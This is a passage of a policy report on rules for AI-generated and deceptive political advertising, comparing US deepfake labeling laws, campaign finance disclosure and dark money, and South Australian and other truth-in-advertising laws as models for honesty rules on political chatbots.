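Lockwood denies breaking the law. He told election officials that the law excludes satire and parody, and appeared ready to argue that nobody could mistake his videos for real events. He also says the law is unconstitutional and calls the complaint another candidate's attempt to use the law as a weapon.

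The argument about realism is serious because Oregon's law applies to a depiction that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" doing something that didn't happen. In the ritual video, Kotek's eyes glow red and Bynum has claws. Commenters quickly pointed out that the videos were AI. This defense would be harder for Blakeman because his ad looks at first like an ordinary campaign commercial.

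A test based on realism could have the odd result of requiring a label on a flattering but believable picture of a candidate but not on a video showing her opponent as a demon. Oregon's other open investigation this year concerns a candidate for county commissioner who may have used AI-generated images of herself.

Exaggerated videos can also mislead. In one of the Citizens for Sanity ads, Talarico rolls out an "Everybody is welcome" mat at a border fence while armed men cheer. Nobody would take it for news footage, but it could easily give a voter a false idea of his policy. Talarico had actually said that the border should have a giant welcome mat and "a lock on the door". An AI label would not correct the false impression, because it comes from leaving out the second half of his statement.

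### Who enforces the rules, and against whom

Both cases began when Democrats complained about a Republican. Rivals help enforce these laws because they watch each other's ads closely, at no cost to the state. But they have little reason to report groups on their own side, and a race without an organized opponent may produce no complaints. Since Republicans sponsored about four-fifths of the known AI ads, even fair enforcement would fall mostly on them. Two cases are too few to show whether enforcement has been fair.

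The fines are small compared with what campaigns spend. Oregon's maximum of $10,000 is about three cents per view of Lockwood's ritual video. Spending averaged roughly $620,000 per ad in Wesleyan's October count. If a campaign values such an ad at what it costs to run and faces a 30% chance of a $10,000 fine, it gains by omitting the label when the label would reduce the ad's effect by more than half a percent. If the fine were certain, that threshold would rise only to 1.6%. Campaign managers may worry more about the prison terms in Louisiana and Maryland than about any of the fines, if they expect prosecutors to seek prison time.

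### Whether labels cost anyone votes

No one appears to have measured whether campaigns that labeled their AI ads in 2026 did worse than campaigns that didn't. Wesleyan counted labels but did not compare the results of the races where they appeared.

We know little about who complied, because the published figures do not divide labels by party. About 51 of the 164 ads in the September count had labels, and about 33 of the 164 came from Democrats, independents or nonpartisan groups. However the labels were divided, Republicans must have run at least 18 of the labeled ads and at least 80 of the unlabeled ones.

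Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, was among those who used a label. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described a Paxton ad in which an AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis. A notice that AI generated some of the video appears at the bottom of the screen at the 20-second mark, so anyone who stopped watching earlier never saw it. Texas is not one of the 28 states that require such a notice.

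Paxton's label also covered only a small part of the advertising in the race. His campaign spent almost nothing on ads between September 8 and 27, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) shows that over the following two weeks, outside groups accounted for 77% of ad spending in the Texas race and 82% in Ohio's Senate race. Even if a candidate in either race had labeled every one of their own ads, those labels would have covered only a minority of the ad spending.

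Talarico won. He was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Those losses do not show that voters penalized the use of AI, let alone its labeling, because Republicans held the White House and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. AI ads were also a small part of the campaign. Even $187 million is less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm, estimated for all campaign ads.

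In an AAPC Foundation poll reported by Greenwood, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% said the same of a campaign using AI to generate a voice like its own candidate's. If voters acted on these views, an honest label could hurt the campaign that uses it. Ridout suspects that the harm differs by party, since Republican leaders have praised AI and their voters are more likely to react to AI ads neutrally or favorably. Republicans would then have less to lose by complying, but most of their ads still had no label.

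The differences between state laws would let researchers properly test the effect of labels. Many television markets cross state lines, so they could look for an AI ad that ran with a label in one state and without it in a neighboring one, and survey viewers in both. They could also follow a single ad that gained a label when a state's 90-day window opened, and check whether donations to the candidate fell. Election results alone probably couldn't show what a label on one ad did, because that effect would be too hard to separate from everything else that affects votes.

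## Campaign finance disclosure and the move to undisclosed money

AI labeling laws are too new to show how campaigns adapt to a partial rule over many elections, but federal donor disclosure has a much longer record. Since the 1970s, some groups that pay for political ads have had to disclose their donors' names, while others running almost identical ads have not.

### Who has to name donors

Candidates, parties and super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names online. Many politically active nonprofits don't have to report theirs. *Disclosure's Last Stand* (Jiang, 2019) lists the main types as "social welfare" groups, unions and trade associations. They can accept donations of any size and spend any amount on politics, as long as this is no more than half of their spending in a year. Some depend on very few donors. *Disclosure's Last Stand*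 reports that the Judicial Crisis Network, a conservative group that campaigns over judicial appointments, received only three donations in 2015–16, and that one group supplied 96.6% of its revenue.

A nonprofit must report to the FEC any ad that uses a phrase such as "vote for" or "vote against". It must also report TV and radio ads about a candidate that run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election (Massoglia, 2025, *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*). But the Center for American Progress (2017) noted that for these TV and radio ads, the nonprofit has to name only donors who gave specifically to fund them. Donors to its general funds stay anonymous.

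In 2026 the 60-day window opened on September 4. A group that ran a TV ad in August telling viewers to call their senator and complain about taxes didn't have to report it unless a primary was near. Groups don't have to report online ads of this kind, whenever they run.

Nonprofits can also give money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as its donor. In 2024 Majority Forward, a nonprofit tied to Democratic leaders in the Senate, gave $81.7 million to Senate Majority PAC. That super PAC funded a new one called WinSenate, which bought ads. Even if every filing was accurate, a voter who looked up WinSenate could trace the money to Senate Majority PAC and then to Majority Forward, but not to the nonprofit's own donors.

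### How the gap opened

In 1974 Congress limited both contributions to federal candidates and spending by campaigns and outside groups. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits as a protection against corruption but struck down the spending limits as a restriction of free speech. It also upheld disclosure, partly because donors' names help voters "place each candidate in the political spectrum more precisely" (quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*). For outside groups, however, the Court limited disclosure to ads that expressly urged people to elect or defeat a candidate.

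Groups responded with ads that attacked candidates but avoided words such as "vote against" and "defeat." The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 extended the reporting rules to some of these ads that aired within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. It also required candidates to state in their own TV and radio ads that they approved the message.

In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed unions and corporations, including nonprofits, to spend unlimited amounts on elections. Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements, and the Court assumed that the new spending would be transparent. But many of the groups it freed to spend did not have to name their donors, and Congress has not required them to since. Later rulings led to super PACs, which must name their donors.

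### Why restricted money moves

Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, argue that political money, like water, flows into another channel when a rule closes one. People spend it because they care who wins and believe that spending helps, and the rule changes neither motive.

They apply this to *Buckley*. Candidates may spend without limit but can accept only a limited amount from each donor, so they spend much of their time asking for money. Donors who have reached the limit still want to influence the race. They can give to a party, or to an independent group if the law restricts parties. If it restricts groups as well, they can buy a newspaper. Wealthy people already pay for communications that aim to sway voters without being about an election. Stephanopoulos (2020), in *Quasi Campaign Finance*, points out that no law requires them to disclose this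 spending.

Unlike single-issue groups, candidates and parties need broad support, which forces them to compromise across many issues. Issacharoff and Karlan therefore expect limits on candidates and parties to move money toward the speakers who are least accountable and most inclined to run attack ads.

Their best evidence comes from Wisconsin, where independent spending rose sharply after contribution limits took effect in 1994. A state commission later described the result as a "two-tiered" system, with tight rules for candidates and parties and almost none for groups that ran "issue" ads. The commission rejected stricter limits on late contributions because they might push more money to those groups.

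In 1998 Senator Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, a leading supporter of campaign finance reform, voluntarily put tight financial limits on his campaign while running against a better-funded opponent. When he began to fall in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a heavy advertising campaign for him. He kept his seat only because these allies, who had made no such pledge, stepped in. In the same way, a group whose chatbots lied could rescue a candidate who had promised to run only honest ones.

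### How much money is undisclosed

In *$1.4 billion in dark money*, Legum (2026) calculated that nonprofits with secret donors had put $1.4 billion into the 2026 midterms by the last reports before the election. The totals for earlier years come from different methods, so the table also shows what each total includes.

| Election | Undisclosed money | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
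| 2012 | About $309 million | Only nonprofits' own spending reported to the FEC | Massoglia |
| 2016 | At least $183 million | Only TV and radio ads | Jiang |
| 2020 | $1 billion | Also gifts to super PACs and online ads | Massoglia |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | As in 2020 | Massoglia |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | Reported spending and gifts to super PACs, up to about two weeks before the election | Legum |

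The 2026 figure appears to show a fall because it leaves out most of the ads that avoid asking for a vote. Counted the same way, the total for the whole 2024 cycle was about $1.34 billion. The 2026 midterms had already passed that with two weeks left, even though a presidential race had raised the 2024 total.

Nonprofits have also changed how they spend on elections. Their own reported spending fell from its 2012 peak to less than $25 million in 2022 and was only $43 million in 2024, but their gifts to super PACs reached $1.3 billion in 2024, more than in the previous two cycles combined. Another $242 million went to TV ads, most of them unreported, and $315 million to online ads.

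Both parties use these channels. In 2024, undisclosed money favored Democrats by about $1.2 billion to $664 million. In the first 18 months of the 2026 cycle, four nonprofits supplied more than a quarter of the $714.6 million raised by the super PACs aligned with the two parties' congressional leaders. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules, found that the two Republican-aligned super PACs received 58% of it.

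In some races, one group with secret donors can pay for a large share of the advertising. By mid-June 2026, advertisers had spent just over $60 million on Maine's Senate race, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). Nearly $20 million of that came from One Nation, a nonprofit tied to Senate Republicans, so the Democratic nominee and his supporters were competing against an advertiser whose donors they couldn't name.

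Openly funded spending grew almost as fast as undisclosed money, so these totals don't show that disclosure caused the shift to undisclosed money. Legum compares the same point in the 2018 and 2026 cycles. Undisclosed money grew more than sixfold between them, and spending by super PACs and similar committees grew about fivefold, to $7.4 billion. Undisclosed money was equivalent to at most 16% of that spending in 2018 and about 19% in 2026, so most of its growth came with the general expansion of outside spending.

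### Contribution limits or disclosure?

Issacharoff and Karlan's evidence mainly concerns contribution limits, which should displace more money than disclosure rules do. A donor who has given a candidate the maximum has to use another channel to give more, even if she doesn't mind being named. A disclosure rule lets her give the candidate as much as before, so she has a reason to use another channel only if she wants to stay anonymous.

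Super PACs help separate the effect of contribution limits from the effect of disclosure, because they can accept gifts of any size but must name their donors. If contribution limits were the only reason to avoid giving to candidates, large donors would give directly to super PACs, and many do. The ten largest known donors gave more than $1 billion in the 2026 cycle, including $436 million from Elon Musk.

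Contribution limits can't be the reason money reaches a super PAC through a nonprofit, since the donor could have given the same amount directly. Secrecy is a likely reason, though some people may have given to the nonprofit for its other work and let its leaders decide how to use the money. The $1.3 billion that took this route in 2024 is therefore a rough upper limit on the amount that donors sent this way to avoid disclosure. It doesn't show how much those donors would have given if they had to be named.

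Comparing donors before and after a rule changes would be a better test. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2012) was designed to make this comparison using state elections, where disclosure laws differ. In the version published in 2016, Wood and Spencer estimated that, on average, fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving when a state made contributions more visible. This is strong evidence that disclosure drives away few ordinary donors, but weaker evidence about how a billionaire would choose between a super PAC and a nonprofit.

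An experiment planned for the 2012 federal elections would have tested donors' reactions more directly. Researchers asked every candidate for Congress to warn prospective donors that their names, addresses and employers would appear online. They intended to compare fundraising by candidates who gave the warning with fundraising by those who did not. *Disclosing disclosure* (2016) explains how the experiment failed.

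Honesty rules are more like disclosure rules than contribution limits, because they don't cap how much a campaign can say. The chatbot experiments suggest that campaigns with a weak case would have the most reason to move their work to unregulated agents.

### Whether voters look at donors' names

Voters seldom seek out donor information. The Institute for Justice (2015), a law firm that opposes many disclosure rules, ran an experiment on a ballot measure. Some participants could choose from 12 newspaper articles, a voter guide and two campaign ads. They opened the sources that mentioned donor data far less often than the others, and reading those sources taught people almost nothing about where interest groups stood. The voter guide did improve their knowledge.

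This is a good reason not to expect much from a public database alone. But reporters and rival campaigns also read the filings and pass on what they find. The Wesleyan Media Project reported on October 30, 2026, that ads in House races were mentioning campaign finance at a record rate, and that pro-Democratic ads were much more likely to mention it. Rivals can attack a candidate over a named donor more easily than a nonprofit over an unknown one. The side that discloses its donors is therefore at a disadvantage even if voters don't read the filings.

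### The same attack from different sponsors

Several experiments have measured that handicap by showing people the same attack ad under different sponsors' names. Voters tend to punish a candidate for attacking an opponent, but the three experiments in *Attacks without Consequence* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) showed that the candidate can avoid some of this punishment if a party runs the ad instead, and more if an independent group does.

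Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, varied the sponsor of an ad in a fictional campaign, the size of the donations to that sponsor, and whether people learned about the donors from a news report or from the ad itself. An attack by an unknown group worked better than the same attack by a candidate, but the advantage disappeared when people learned who the group's donors were. Groups funded by small donors did no better after disclosure than groups funded by large ones, so disclosure gave grassroots groups no advantage over groups that relied on a few rich people.

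Dowling and Wichowsky's earlier study, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain*, also found that people supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who had paid for the ad, so anonymity helped the sponsor and hurt the candidate.

In a larger test, *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) compared the lines that sponsors put at the end of their ads. The 2,020 participants, recruited online, read about an invented state senate race, rated both candidates and watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson. In most versions, the sponsor was "USA Forward", a name the researchers made up.

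| Line at the end of the ad | Damage to Erickson's rating, compared with an ad with no line |
|---|---|
| Paid for and approved by his opponent | Smaller |
| Paid for by USA Forward, with its top donors and their gifts | Smaller, but within chance |
| Paid for by USA Forward | No measurable difference |
| Paid for by USA Forward, "which does not disclose the identity of its donors" | No measurable difference |

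All versions hurt Erickson badly, though the line affected how much. His rating fell by more than a point on a five-point scale with every line, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him.

The candidate who put his name to the attack persuaded people less than an anonymous sponsor would have. The federal rule that candidates must personally approve their ads doesn't apply to outside groups, so it gives a candidate another reason to let a friendly group do the attacking. The test can't isolate the effect of the approval, though, because the same line revealed that the opponent had paid for the ad.

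People ignored the admission that USA Forward hid its donors, although the disclosure models predict that voters would hold this against the group. Dowling and colleagues suspect that the wording was too subtle for most viewers, and an earlier experiment had found that telling people about a group's secrecy could damage its credibility. Still, the result casts doubt on one way to repair a partial honesty rule, which is to require unregulated agents to say that they are unregulated.

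In a real campaign, a candidate may not escape blame so easily. Goodliffe and Herrnson cite research showing that voters find it hard to tell a candidate's messages from those of outside groups and may blame the candidate for attacks he didn't control. The candidate could then lose support over the group's dishonesty as well as over his own ads.

None of these experiments measured how accurate voters' beliefs were, and weakening an attack doesn't always make those beliefs more accurate. The ad said that Erickson had voted twice to raise his own pay. If a real senator had done so, a voter who dismissed the charge because she disliked the donors would be worse informed.

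### An election in the laboratory

van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, in *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (2026), did measure whether disclosure led people to vote for what they wanted. The experiment placed participants, mostly students in Vienna, in groups of four. One played an interest group and the others were voters. Two voters formed a majority who wanted one party in "state one" and the other party in "state two". The third voter, the minority, wanted the reverse.

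Only the interest group knew the true state. It had a two-thirds chance of sharing the majority's interests and otherwise shared the minority's, and it could send any message. A voter earned 90 points for picking the party that suited her, 27 for picking the other and 60 for abstaining. For the first 40 rounds, the group could tell different voters different things, and voters didn't know whose interests it shared. The researchers then required some groups to reveal their interests, some to send every voter the same message, and some to do both. The rules stayed the same for the rest.

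The main results come from 144 of the 432 participants.

| | No rule | Same message for everyone | Interests disclosed | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voters' average points | 67.7 | 66.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Minority voters' average points | 61.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Majority's party wins, sender on its side | 72% | 52% | 88% | 80% |
| Majority's party loses, sender against it | 53% | 46% | 50% | 30% |

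With no rule, minority voters earned barely more than the 60 points they could have had by abstaining every time. Disclosure clearly helped majority voters. The paper also describes a significant gain for minority voters, but their overall gain of about five points could be due to chance. Their gain was large only when the sender was on their side.

Disclosure helped voters judge which senders to believe. Before disclosure, majority voters trusted a hostile sender 77% of the time and a friendly one 74% of the time. Afterward, their trust fell to 42% for hostile senders and rose to 91% for friendly ones. In the advertising experiments, naming donors only weakened the message. The results may differ because voters can only guess what a group wants from a list of donors, while the laboratory rule showed them for certain whether the sender wanted the same thing they did.

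Disclosure alone didn't stop hostile senders from getting the majority's party defeated. Their success rate fell clearly only when they also had to send everyone the same message. A sender that can tell each voter something different, as a chatbot does in every conversation, can still exploit the divisions among voters.

Requiring one message for all voters without revealing the sender's interests made the outcome worse when the sender was on the majority's side. The majority's party won 52% of the time instead of 72%, because minority voters also received the accurate message and used it to vote the other way, in their own interests.

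Every sender in a given round was under the same rule, so the experiment didn't test partial coverage, but its payoffs suggest what would happen. A majority voter should follow a message only if it is more than about 52% likely to be true. When two-thirds of senders are on her side, she should trust a sender who reveals nothing. If half of the friendly senders disclosed their interests and no hostile ones did, friendly and hostile senders would be equally common among those who stayed silent, so she should ignore a silent sender and abstain. Partial disclosure would protect her, but she would also ignore friendly senders who hadn't disclosed. It works only if she notices that a sender hasn't disclosed, and viewers of the USA Forward ad gave this little weight even when the ad pointed it out.

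Van Gils and colleagues also model voters who hear from many senders. If interests are public, one message from a sender who shares a voter's interests is enough for her to learn the truth. But if interests are secret and messages can differ, minority voters learn nothing, however many messages they receive.

### What carries over to AI agents

Campaigns can easily move political work to outside groups. Recent FEC rulings let candidates cooperate with super PACs on canvassing and getting out the vote, and Donald Trump's 2024 campaign left much of this work in swing states to a super PAC run by Musk. If an honesty rule covered only candidates' chatbots, a campaign could likewise leave conversations with voters to an outside group.

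In the worked example, the voter has a 40% prior and can't tell bound agents from free ones. If the rule covers 60% of agents, her accuracy is 76%. If a quarter of the bound agents' work moves to free agents, coverage falls to 45% and her accuracy to 67%. If half of it moves, coverage falls to 30% and she gains nothing from listening, but if she still believes coverage is 60%, her accuracy drops to 58%, slightly worse than if she hadn't listened. A legislature would therefore need to measure coverage after campaigns have adapted.

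Sponsorship rules also carry over to political AI agents, because anyone with access to the payment records can check who paid. The main difficulty is that a sponsor's real name may reveal very little. *Reading the Fine Print* notes that groups often choose names that suggest a grassroots movement, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". A chatbot could truthfully sign its messages "Neighbors for Dry Basements" without mentioning the developer who pays for it.

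*DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, describes a bill that would require video, text and audio ads by outside groups to identify the groups' top funders. In the USA Forward experiment, a line naming top funders was the most promising one for a group's ad. The bill would let an organization pay for its election spending from a separate fund and disclose only the donors to that fund. It would also extend the "stand by your ad" rule to online ads, including ones that attack or promote a candidate without asking for a vote. These ad requirements would apply to a chatbot's replies only if the replies count as ads.

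A chatbot's honesty is much harder to check than a donor's name. An organization has one list of donors, which an official can compare with bank records, but a chatbot says something different to each person. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments made more than 22 checkable claims per conversation. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 people who replied to the Wisconsin assistant would have received over 200,000 claims, each of which might be true, false, or accurate but misleading.

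An enforcement office would have to rely on a random sample of saved conversations. Publishing the sample, with voters' details removed, would also make it harder for an agent to tell different groups of voters contradictory things. Voters would regain some of the benefit they had when the Vienna senders gave them all the same message, without requiring a chatbot to give everyone the same answer.

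## Laws against false political claims that cover only some speakers

Enforcing a ban on false political claims means deciding what is true. South Australia outlawed misleading political ads in 1985, and since 1997 its electoral commissioner has had the power to request retractions. American courts have struck down several state laws against campaign lies. US television stations can still reject an ad for being false if it comes from an outside group, but not if it comes from a candidate.

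### South Australia's ban on misleading facts

South Australia's government hoped its law would be a template for other states, as former premier Mike Rann recalls in the interviews summarized by Ng (2024), in *Truth in Political Advertising Laws*. It applies to anyone responsible for an ad in a state election, including parties, candidates, outside groups and individuals. The Electoral Commission of South Australia can ask the advertiser to withdraw a misleading ad and publish a retraction. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for an individual and A$25,000 for an organization. Refusing to comply can even void an election result, according to Farrell (2026), in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn’t everyone else?*

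The commissioner can act only if an ad presents a statement as fact, the statement is both inaccurate and misleading, and the error is material. Opinions and predictions are exempt, and statements that are true but misleading, such as the text about State Senator Hale's March vote, probably are too. But the advertiser doesn't have to know that a claim is false, so a party can break the law by mistake.

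In the 2022 state election, the Labor Party advertised that ambulance ramping, in which ambulances queue outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever". But ambulances had waited 1,522 hours in February 2022, down 47% from 2,868 hours the previous October. The Liberals, the main center-right party, complained, and the commissioner ordered Labor to withdraw the ad and publish a retraction. The commissioner could not have acted if Labor had called ramping a disgrace, because that would have been an opinion.

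### What the parties say they changed

In the fullest evaluation, *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*, Monash University law professor Ng (2025) draws on 34 interviews with politicians, party officials, electoral commissioners and others. In South Australia, Labor's head office won't approve election material without evidence for each claim. One party told Ng it had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping material because of a single word or sentence.

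That is many times the maximum fine, so the party must have feared something else. For these parties, the main penalty for a false claim is bad publicity. Former premier Jay Weatherill explained that a ruling against a party becomes a major news story, and the party loses a day of a four-week campaign.

The South Australians all told Ng that the law had not discouraged legitimate speech or damaged the commission's reputation for neutrality. But many of them had made, enforced or campaigned under the law, and the study recorded their opinions but did not measure the accuracy of ads. Party officials in places without such a law also said they check their ads, because being caught lying is embarrassing. The law may therefore have changed less than the South Australians believe.

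Researchers could test this, because the same parties advertise to the same South Australians in federal elections, where the state law doesn't apply. If the law works, a party's state ads should contain fewer false claims than its federal ads. A former party official told Ng that campaigns elsewhere are run in ways that would be impossible in South Australia, but that is one person's impression.

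### Complaints as a campaign tactic

Rulings attract publicity, which gives campaigns a reason to complain about each other. Farrell reports 63 objections to misleading ads in 2010, which led to two requests for removal. In 2022 there were 122 objections and 12 requests. Ng's interviewees said that in the 2018 and 2022 elections both major parties filed multiple complaints to "bog the other side down". A former party official called the law "a tool in the toolkit to be exploited".

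The success rate of complaints rose from 3% to 10%, when it should have fallen if the additional complaints had been mostly baseless. This suggests that at least some of the new complaints had merit, although two elections are too few to establish a trend and the commission may have applied different standards in each. Social media also gave parties more material to complain about.

Still, nine in ten complaints about misleading ads in 2022 led to no request for removal. The Electoral Commission of South Australia's *Candidate Briefing Session* (2026) reports that the commission upheld 55 of the 222 alleged breaches of all kinds that year. If the only misleading-ad complaints it upheld were the 12 that led to removal requests, it upheld 43 of the 100 other complaints, about matters such as missing sponsors' names and the display of posters. It is apparently harder to establish that an ad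 is false than that it lacks a sponsor's name.

The commissioner has ruled against both Liberal and Labor politicians. In 2018 he found that Liberal leader Steven Marshall had misled voters by claiming that his energy policy would save households more than $300, because many of the savings would have happened anyway. He also found against a Labor senator who had accused the Liberals of a secret plan to cut the state's share of tax revenue. The senator published a retraction, but Marshall at first did not, according to SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims*.

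Winners can also exaggerate a ruling. In a press release on November 15, 2024, the day before a by-election, the Premier of South Australia (2024) publicized a new finding against the Liberals and added that the commissioner had recently found they "lied" about a "lettuce tax". But a finding under the law requires only that a statement was inaccurate and misleading, not that anyone lied. A voter who trusted the release would have learned something true about the tax, but would also have come to believe, without proof, that the Liberals had lied.

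Handling complaints takes up much of the commissioner's time when there is an election to run. Farrell reports that earlier commissioners spent almost all their time on complaints, and the current one planned for 2026 to double the staff investigating claims. Ng recommends letting the commissioner dismiss vexatious complaints and setting clearer deadlines for the rest.

### Rulings that come too late

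During a 2024 by-election in the Adelaide seat of Dunstan, the Liberals advertised that Labor had a new "GP patient tax". The commission tweeted at the party less than 24 hours before the polls opened. The Liberals posted a correction less than an hour before the polls closed, according to AAP's *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by-election*. A critic quoted by The New Daily (2022) argued that dishonest campaigns only want a claim to last one day of news coverage and don't mind withdrawing it afterward.

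Early voting makes the problem worse. According to the South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *2026 state and voice election review*, nearly 1.17 million people voted in the state's March 2026 election, including about 455,000 who voted in person before election day and another 131,500 who voted by post. A correction published on election day would have come too late for about half of these voters.

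It's unclear how well the law worked in 2026. Farrell found no reports of an objection or a retraction by the day before the vote, and thought the law had helped calm the campaign. But complaints may not become public while the commission is considering them. The commission had also told candidates that it would accept only written complaints with proof, submitted through its website, and would not gather evidence itself. Fewer complaints could therefore mean that ads were more accurate or that complaining was harder.

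After the election, the state government appointed Tom Rogers, a former head of the federal electoral commission, to review how the state commission ran it. The review covers whether the commission decided complaints about misleading ads promptly and consistently and acted on them properly. The report is due by the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Review to examine deeply worrying election failures*.

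### What the law leaves out

South Australians also vote in federal elections, where the law bans only claims that mislead people about how to vote. In the 2022 federal campaign, the conservative group Advance ran ads showing a tick in a ballot square and the words "CCP says Vote Labor" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Farrell explains that the federal commission objected to the tick because Australians have to number their ballots. Advance replaced the tick with a number and could keep its claim about the Communist Party.

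Even in state elections, the law covers only ads, so a candidate can repeat a retracted claim in an interview or a debate. Ordinary-looking social media posts may be a larger gap. The Point's *Perfectly legal to lie report exposes gaps in political ad laws* (2026) reports that in a study of the 2025 federal election, paid content made up only 3% of the ads that participants received, because advertisers preferred targeted posts that looked like users' own. The finding shows how much an ad rule could miss, but not that such a rule drives campaigns away from ads, since there was no federal truth law to avoid.

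South Australia now has separate rules for AI. An AI-generated election ad must be labeled as one, and it can't show a real person doing something they didn't do unless that person has agreed in writing. But the commission's briefing defines these ads as ones with content generated "wholly" by AI, so a video that mixes AI with real footage might be exempt from both rules.

A new ban on political robocalls covers even fewer speakers. It applies to parties, candidates and members of parliament, but the briefing doesn't list outside groups. The ban is also limited to recorded messages and computer-scripted polls or research. A union or business group could apparently still use an AI agent to phone voters.

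The state's commissioner told Ng that the general ban on misleading ads covers bulk texts and robocalls. A chatbot's reply to one person is less obviously an ad. Even if it counts as one, a rival campaign won't see the reply and so can't complain about it. To complain, the voter would have to suspect that something was wrong, save the conversation and find the proof herself.

Ng's interviewees listed other gaps, including untraceable material, fake grassroots groups, and "push polls", which spread attacks in the form of survey questions. The interviewees didn't show that any of these had grown because the law restricted ordinary ads. Displacement is plausible in South Australia, but nobody has demonstrated it.

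There is also no good evidence about whether voters know which claims the law covers. The Australia Institute, a think tank that supports truth laws, found in polling that 84% of Australians wanted them, but that doesn't show how many South Australians know what their law does. Several people Ng interviewed outside the state worried that a narrow law would lead voters to trust every political ad. As the worked example showed, voters who overestimate a rule's coverage can be worse off than if there were no rule. If most South Australians have never heard of the law, it can't mislead them this way, but it also can't make them more likely to believe accurate ads.

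### A second Australian law

The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra, adopted nearly the same wording and first used it in the October 2024 election. The people Ng interviewed there knew of only a few complaints. The commissioner upheld one, against a Labor ad that quoted the Liberals' deputy leader, Leanne Castley, as saying women should "definitely not be allowed abortions". She actually thought abortions should not be readily available on request.

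All the ACT interviewees supported the law but said it hadn't changed how their parties checked ads. Labor's state secretary said almost every ad already cited its sources. A Green member of the assembly thought parties had made fewer wild statements than in earlier elections. If the parties' checking really didn't change, something else may explain any drop in such statements.

Delays were a problem here too. The Independents for Canberra complained about a Labor ad three and a half weeks before the election and got a decision one or two days before it, too late to dispute. Elections ACT's *Frequently asked questions* warns that the commissioner may not resolve every complaint before voting ends. The president of the Canberra Liberals objected that a misleading ad had run on television during the Australian football grand final while the retraction appeared only on social media. Elections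 ACT's *Misleading electoral advertising* says the commissioner can specify the form of a retraction, so the law already allows a retraction that more closely matches the ad.

Labor's state secretary gave the clearest example of an unregulated speaker when describing anonymous letters left in people's mailboxes. One letter told an entire suburb that the government was going to knock down all the houses and build apartments. The claim was false, but the letter was unsigned, so nobody could be ordered to retract it.

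The letters do suggest how a voter might recognize speakers the law can reach. Australian election ads must name the person who authorized them, so a voter could be more suspicious of a claim that names no one. This signal is imperfect because federal ads carry the same kind of line, yet no truth law covers them. But an AI agent's messages could carry a similar line that links to an official list of agents bound by the honesty rules.

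In June 2026, a committee of the territory's parliament suggested going further. Its *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral Act* (ACT Legislative Assembly, 2026) recommends that the government consider banning the use of candidates' names and likenesses without their consent. Taken literally, this would ban deepfakes of an opponent, but also accurate ads about the opponent's voting record.

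### Why other places have hesitated

Australia's federal parliament passed a law against misleading political ads in 1984 and repealed it soon afterward. The government introduced another bill in November 2024, but it didn't pass before the 2025 election. In New South Wales, more than 31,500 people signed a petition for a state law, but neither major party has committed to passing one before the 2027 election, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026).

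Electoral commissioners are among the main opponents of these laws. Those Ng consulted in Victoria and New South Wales feared that judging ads would make them look partisan and distract them from running elections. AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies* reports that the federal commission's acting head said voters should judge for themselves. South Australia's commission seems to have kept its reputation while judging ads, but the work has taken a lot of its time.

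Britain's law is narrower in the subjects it covers, banning false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct but not about policy. A politician can therefore lie about an opponent's tax plan but not about her criminal record. A court can void the election and bar the offender from office for three years, but Ng cites only one case in which a court has found a breach in a parliamentary election.

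The Welsh Government's Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed a broader rule. It called for an offense of making false or misleading statements of fact to affect which candidates win seats in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The bill came too late to apply to the May 2026 election, so there is no evidence yet of how the rule would work. Welsh voters would still have weaker protection in UK general elections, as South Australians do in federal ones.

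### American television: candidates free, outside groups under review

American broadcasting law binds candidates less tightly than outside groups, the reverse of most partial rules. Under the Communications Act, a station that carries a candidate's ad can't censor it. Commercial stations must also sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office, so they can't refuse a Senate candidate for being dishonest. The protection applies to ads that include the candidate's own voice or image.

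In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that a station can't be liable for defamatory statements in a candidate's ad if it has no power to remove them. A Senate candidate in North Dakota had accused a farmers' organization of a communist conspiracy, and the organization sued the station that broadcast the speech. The target of a false ad can still sue the candidate.

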